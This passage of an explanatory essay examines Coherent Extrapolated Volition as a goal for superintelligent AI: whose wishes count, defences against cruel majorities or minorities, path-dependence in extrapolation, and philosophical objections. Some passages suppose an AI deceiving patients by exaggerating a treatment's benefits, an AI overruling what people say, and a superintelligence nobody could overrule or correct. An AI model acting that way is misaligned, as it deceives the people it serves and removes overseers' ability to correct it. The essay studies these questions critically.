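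A short list of good principles would also leave out most human drives. Human psychology contains hundreds of them, and even if programmers could transfer ten perfectly, the AI would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

Finally, CEV might give people less to fight over. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about whether the mass of the electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ or 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But they could agree on an AI that weighs the evidence. In the same way, people who disagree about morality could agree on CEV before anyone knows what it will recommend.

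The comparison isn't exact, because an electron has one mass and people's extrapolated volitions may differ. Arbital accepts this but points out that Alice still can't expect Carol to favor Alice's volition over Bob's without some reason to think it is closer to Carol's own. This argument works best while nobody can guess the outcome, since someone who confidently expects to end up in a minority has less reason to agree.

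### Whose volitions count

The *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates, consists of all living humans. Arbital discusses adding other mammals, the dead, and thinking beings elsewhere in the universe. If including them is a good idea, extrapolated humans can decide to do it, but programmers who include them from the start may make a permanent mistake. Animals could have very strange extrapolated wishes, and they might outvote humans and choose to rule over other, suffering animals.

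But contributors to the project could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity, by extrapolating only themselves and trusting their own volitions to bring in everyone else if that were right. So Arbital also relies on a political reason for including everyone alive. Unlike dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, living people can support the project, oppose it or resent being left out. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people might settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

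Small children and uncontacted tribes can't effectively complain either, yet Arbital includes them. The reasons are that ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting future would be unkind, their relatives might object, and excluding them would complicate the rule for whom to include. Many animals will live in that future too, so the rule is partly a matter of convenience.

A commenter on the entry doubts that equal weights for everyone alive stand out. A rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

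One reply is that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over shares. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes would still conflict. So fairness is a better argument for equal weighting than keeping the peace.

### A selfish majority

If only 20% of people cared about others after the AI extrapolated their volitions, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. They might even vote to exclude the 20%. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that CEV did not rule this out. He still refused to start with a bill of rights, because that would impose the programmers' views on humanity, and he thought he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down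 ten. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights to whatever replaced the initial dynamic.

Arbital takes up a version in which 90% of people are selfish and would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their wishes outweigh even strong objections. Here the case for sharing control begins to fail. Being fair to the majority would mean being unfair to the artificial people they hurt. Arbital's proposed solution has three stages:

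1. The AI works out everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them vote yes or no on the result.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result.
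3. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely and its makers reconsider.

The AI also removes strategic voting, so that contributors don't reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one at the next stage. People might protest that the second stage excludes their selfish side. Arbital replies that if acting without regard for others is acceptable, they have no grounds to complain when the contributors act without regard for them.

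The check gives contributors a power nobody else has, which weakens the claim to fairness. But they can't use it to impose the future they prefer. The AI consults only their extrapolated selves, so the real contributors don't have to look at the result and be tempted to change it. The check protects the artificial people only if the contributors turn out kinder than the majority.

### Extortion by one percent

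A cruel minority could also be dangerous, depending on how the AI combines people's wishes. One option is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain and can use their limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. Bostrom designed it for people unsure which ethical theory is true. Bargaining needs a baseline for what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has a chance of being randomly chosen as dictator.

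Thomas Cederborg objected that this baseline could be disastrous, and Yudkowsky summarized the objection in his 2023 note to the Arbital entry. Suppose that 1% of people would genuinely like to create Hell for everyone except themselves. Count a world in which nothing happens as 0, a world run by any of the other 99% as +1 for that group, and Hell as −100. The random-dictator baseline is then worth this much to the 99%:

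0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to let the 1% use all the world's resources as they like in return for not creating Hell. More generally, if the harm is *h* times as large as the good, a group can get this concession once its share of the population exceeds 1/(1 + *h*). With *h* at 100 the threshold is just under 1%, and with *h* at 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

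Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans at their current level of intelligence probably shouldn't try.

The 2004 proposal has no such lottery. Its rules would also block the creation of Hell, because that is a very specific outcome that nearly everyone would strongly oppose. But giving more weight to strong feelings, which lets a few vegans protect animals, also gives more influence to people who strongly want to hurt others. Designers would need to prevent that without taking away the vegans' influence.

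### A goal for the second AI

Arbital advises against using CEV for a project's first advanced AI. An AI pursuing CEV would act independently on an open-ended mission, which makes mistakes harder to contain. Even "know more" is a complicated idea that seems to involve value judgments. Programmers might first need an AI that understands what they mean by their instructions, and building that might require an AI that can learn goals.

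The first AI should instead be a *Task AGI*, a general AI that carries out limited jobs, one of which would be to get humanity out of immediate danger. Rival groups can then agree in advance on CEV as the next step. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, rejects the broader idea that developers need to build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe. If he is right, nobody needs a goal as demanding as CEV to make the next generation of AI safe.

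Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that even humanity's extrapolated volition could not override. Such an AI could help write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. If exaggerating a treatment's benefits would persuade more patients to take it, and extrapolated humanity would approve, an AI following CEV would deceive the patients, while an AI bound by these constraints would not.

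Kazeev and Phan argue that almost any goal depends on accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and that developers can already test AI systems for these qualities. Yudkowsky's objection to a bill of rights applies here too, since people who fix a rule in advance may choose the wrong one. But Kazeev and Phan would publish their constraints and let people challenge them. That suits an AI that people can still correct, but it would be harder with a superintelligence that nobody could overrule.

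CEV also came up in November 2026, in a dispute over whether humanity should hand control of its future to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes opposition to similar ideas held at the AI company Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will.

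Zhou's essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's reply, rejected CEV by name: "Nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition that can be outsourced." Zhou thinks each person, like each society, is a coalition of wills struggling for control. In Zhou's view, any permanent settlement would leave permanent losers, and no single power deserves authority over all the wills.

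CEV differs from Alexander's suggestion because the AI would act on its predictions of what people would want, not on its own view of what is best. Yudkowsky considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god". He wanted CEV to provide emergency help while people grew wiser, after which their direct votes could take over. This wouldn't satisfy Zhou, because in the meantime the AI could overrule what people actually say. And if people are as divided within themselves as Zhou believes, the AI may find few shared wishes to act on.

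## Whether extrapolation gives one answer, for one person and for humanity

If Zhou is right that each person is a coalition of rival wills, CEV has a problem even before the AI compares different people. Extrapolating a single person might give several answers, depending on how the AI does it.

### The same lessons in a different order

Suppose Fred gives a distant stranger's welfare 0.2 times the weight he gives a neighbor's. He has not yet seen a truthful film about what malaria does to a child, or read research showing that vivid stories move people's sympathies more than numbers do.

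If Fred sees the film first, it shakes him, and he raises the weight to 0.8. When he later reads the research, he decides that the film showed him something he had been ignoring, and he keeps his new values. If he reads the research first, he watches the film warily, attributes most of his reaction to the filmmaker's skill, and moves the weight only to 0.3. The two Freds know the same facts and neither has made an obvious mistake, but they would give away a fortune very differently.

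This is *path-dependence*. Let A(m) be the mind m after it has learned A and adjusted to it, let B(m) be the same for B, and let V(m) be what m ultimately wants. Extrapolating m is path-dependent for A and B if

V(B(A(m))) ≠ V(A(B(m))).

If A is the film and B is the research, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.3. Path-dependence differs from spread because even perfect predictions of both results might not determine which one the AI should use.

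Asking the two Freds won't settle it, because one thinks the other is callous and the other thinks the first was manipulated by a film. Teaching Fred both lessons at once only adds a third route. But the AI could run every route and look for what the results share. If Fred ends every route giving strangers a weight of 0.3 or higher, the AI has learned that he now cares less about them than he would after any route.

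### Advisers who have lived every life

Philosophers had already found similar problems in ideal-advisor theories such as Railton's. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Sobel assumes that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. Someone who has been famous for years, for example, can't find out what it is like to grow old in a village and never want to leave. An adviser who tried out lives one after another would be in Fred's position. So Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

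One of his four objections is that there are too many advisers. People's outlooks change, so there is a fully informed Lonnie for every moment of Lonnie's life, and these advisers may disagree. Picking one, say the Lonnie of next March, would be arbitrary, and combining them all requires a rule for trading off their views.

Another objection is that remembering a life isn't the same as living it. When the memories return, the adviser looks back on each life with an outlook the person living it never had, and may misjudge it. Sobel also thinks the process might drive the adviser insane.

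Finally, an adviser used to near perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. People sometimes think this way about living with severe brain damage. The adviser would be reacting to the contrast with their own life, so the conclusion would be weak evidence of how good the actual life is.

Yudkowsky suspects that this last objection depends on a quirk in how people feel losses, which typically hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, Lonnie's is worth 40, and being dead is worth 0. The adviser sees Lonnie's life as a loss of 60, which feels like −120 and so seems worse than death at 0. This comparison mixes two scales, because death measured from the adviser's position is a loss of 100 and would feel like −200. An AI has to remove such inconsistencies anyway before it can act on anyone's wishes, and it would then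 rank Lonnie's life, at 40, above death, at 0.

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that the theories she criticized require the adviser to grasp every way the person's life might go, imaginatively as well as intellectually. But understanding a life from the inside may take the temperament of the person who lives it, and nobody can be both timid and fearless. Rosati also denied that the adviser's judgments have authority over us, because our ideals about what kind of person to be can conflict with our present motives.

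Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivation. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, Beaulieu also argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate very different outlooks. Gwern objects that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. For example, someone might have to decide what to do about a bomb that goes off if a certain computer program ever finishes, and no method can tell for every program whether it will.

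### A parliament of selves

Gwern's point helps an AI more than it helps a philosopher trying to define what is good for Lonnie, because an AI can tolerate some error in its estimate of his good, while a definition is supposed to be right in every case. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Chris Williamson relied on this difference in 2013 when considering whether Sobel's objections threaten CEV. They proposed that the AI simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions would vote and bargain in a parliament like Bostrom's.

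The parliament gives the many voices a way to reach a decision. It also avoids both objections about memory, since no member has to live every life or recover from amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it doesn't clearly deal with the adviser who thinks Lonnie would be better off dead. The members also lack the experience to compare every life, so they may overrate or underrate parts of their own lives.

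Other difficulties become problems of how to design the parliament. If most of the lives open to someone would drive that person mad, choosing members at random would put the mad in charge. Fred's case shows that the choice of members matters even when all of them are sane. If the parliament averages its members' values, one Fred who saw the film first and one who read the research first would settle on 0.55. Adding a second Fred who read the research first would lower the average to about 0.47. So the designer still has to decide how many seats each route gets, even without having to choose a single route for Fred.

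### Who chooses the improvements

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that no fact about a person settles this choice for them. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human concept covers and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. If galaxy Joe's attitudes determine what is valuable for Carlsmith, then galaxy Joe is right. But if the process that produced galaxy Joe went wrong, he has no more authority over Carlsmith's values than an alien would.

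Carlsmith looks for a way to tell which extrapolation process is right. Requiring full information isn't enough, because people could know every fact and still not know how to settle conflicts among the things they want for their own sake. He could use whatever process he favors today, but he may be undecided about that too, and he would have no way to catch mistakes in his present opinion. Or he could use the process he would favor after being improved. That is circular, and almost any process can pass this test, since even someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

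Yudkowsky had anticipated the circularity in 2004. He wrote that you can ask what "wiser" would mean to you if you knew more and thought faster, though not what it would mean if you were wiser. That improved self can then define the next step, and so on until the answer stops changing. This breaks the circle because it begins with the person as they are. But it doesn't specify which facts the AI should teach first, so each Fred could reach his own stable answer.

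Carlsmith concludes that he should treat his possible selves as advisers and decide for himself how far to trust each one. He thinks some choices would still be mistakes for him, such as torturing cats, which hardly any plausible version of him would want to do. Where the versions disagree, he thinks he creates his values by choosing. People can make such choices as they go along, but an AI that acts on predictions of what people would want needs a rule in advance for settling these disagreements, and whoever writes that rule makes part of the choice for everyone.

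### Helping someone with circular preferences

A person's present wants can also be inconsistent. Arbital gives the example of someone who would pick onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No ranking can represent these choices, because onions would have to rank both above and below mushrooms. Experiments in behavioral economics have produced circular choices like this in real people.

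You can still help this person. You could offer all three toppings and see which one they pick, work out which they would enjoy most, or leave the choice to them and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. An AI with enough computing power could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the answer depended heavily on how the AI explained the circularity, it could go back to one of the simpler methods. It would be much less helpful to refuse to serve them, to bring your own favorite topping, or to give pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best.

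A wrong topping does little harm, so it hardly matters which method the helper uses. The stakes are higher in Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where you know that if you marry, you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single, you will prefer to be married. This is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense, and better prediction won't remove it, since you already know how both choices would turn out. A helper could describe both lives in detail but would have no stable preference of yours to act on.

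### Disputes that facts might settle

People might agree more after extrapolation than they do now. Yudkowsky points out that many disputes come from different guesses about facts, and others from poor reasoning, so better knowledge and more thought should reduce them. Other disputes come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or that we would want left out of our volitions.

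In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill accept part of this. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think much of today's moral agreement would not last. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want people to be healthy, because health helps with both. With far more powerful technology, the first might aim for lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would find nearly worthless.

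People also agree to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An AI that removed such pressures might find more disagreement than people express today.

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same spot and walk 10 meters are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly. People have done little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of their present views doesn't show whether they would end up close after much more.

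The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. Correcting a shared factual mistake would pull them together, and CEV's rule that people grow up together in the extrapolation might too. Yudkowsky would also allow the AI to stop at a medium distance if people's wishes agree there. The comparison raises a more serious problem for long extrapolations, which he already wanted the AI to treat with caution.

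Even people who converged on one moral theory might not want the same future. Two people who both came to believe that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought sees no reason why different people's reflection would settle all these questions the same way, unless there are moral facts to discover. If there are, they might seem so strange that people who learned them wouldn't act on them.

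But Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they consider a narrow target. CEV needs much less agreement to get started, because people with incompatible ideas of perfect happiness can still agree on preventing a disaster.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind question the search for shared goals more directly. In their 2024 theory of appropriateness, people follow the standards that fit a situation, so they behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. These standards also differ between groups and change over time. If human morality works this way, there is no single hidden goal behind everyone's conduct for an AI to find. CEV could still find agreement on rules that would let people with different standards live together, but it would give much less guidance on how they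 should live.

### When love adds up and hatred doesn't cancel

Yudkowsky also expects agreement because he thinks love unites people's wishes more than hatred does. The hatreds between Israelis and Palestinians, and between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, pull in opposite directions. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser.

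For example, suppose 45 people belong to one group and 45 to another. Each of them gives +1 to their own group's welfare and −1 to the other's. Another 10 people give +1 to both. Each group gets 45 − 45 + 10 = +10, so the 10 benevolent people decide the result.

The cancellation works only if the groups are about the same size. If one has 70 members and the other has 20, the larger group gets 70 − 20 + 10 = +60 and the smaller gets 20 − 70 + 10 = −40. Simple addition would then lead the AI to harm the minority. Yudkowsky has other protections, which do more to prevent this than the cancellation does. Strong opposition counts heavily, and many people might not want their hatred to count.

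Benevolent wishes can also conflict. A missionary and an atheist may both love everyone and want opposite things for them. Extrapolation might settle that dispute by showing who is right about God, but it might not settle a dispute over whether a life of constant bliss is good for the person living it.

### Several endpoints, or none

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolation might not give a single answer, because different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. The AI could survey them to see whether one stood out. If none did, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He added that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's future as much as the programmers' own choices did.

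He can be relaxed about this if all the endpoints are good. But the people at each endpoint would approve of where they ended up, as each Fred does, so their approval is no evidence that the endpoint is good. Someone outside the process has to check, which is one reason he considered a Last Judge.

Humanity may also not want anything coherent. Yudkowsky thinks the AI must be able to conclude this, because forcing an answer would mean answering some other question. The AI could first try a few definitions, for example by varying how far it extrapolates people and trying two different orders for the steps. If none produced agreement, it would stop.

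Arbital makes less allowance for a complete failure to find agreement. If an extrapolation found no sense in which most people want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip maximizer, it would be more reasonable to doubt the method than to conclude that people don't mind. But if a project kept revising the method and got an acceptable result only after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose flaws nobody could detect.

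### How much agreement is enough

The AI may act only where people's wishes agree, but Yudkowsky never says how much agreement is enough. A percentage alone couldn't define the threshold, because strong feelings count for more than weak ones. He guesses that wishes are most likely to agree where the need is most obvious, so the AI could at least provide emergency help.

The programmers would have to choose the first threshold. If they set it very high, the AI might prevent extinction and do little else. A lower threshold would let it do more good but also impose more on people who object. The AI could later revise the threshold, but the first setting affects which revisions can pass, so different settings might lead to different futures for all of humanity, which is another case of path-dependence.

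Leaving a matter alone also favors the people who gain from the way things are, because they get what they want without having to win agreement. For example, people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. If extrapolated humanity were split over whether this is wrong, an AI that stayed out of the dispute would let the slaughter continue.

Trade might help where people still disagree. Forethought imagines that most people want a future that matches ordinary moral views, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is between 5% and 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of under 1%.

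An AI following CEV could arrange such a division if people's extrapolated volitions agreed on it, even if they disagreed about how to use the galaxies. But the division works only if each group can accept what the other does with its share. Someone who thinks it is wrong to make conscious beings suffer anywhere won't accept a division that prevents it in only one galaxy.
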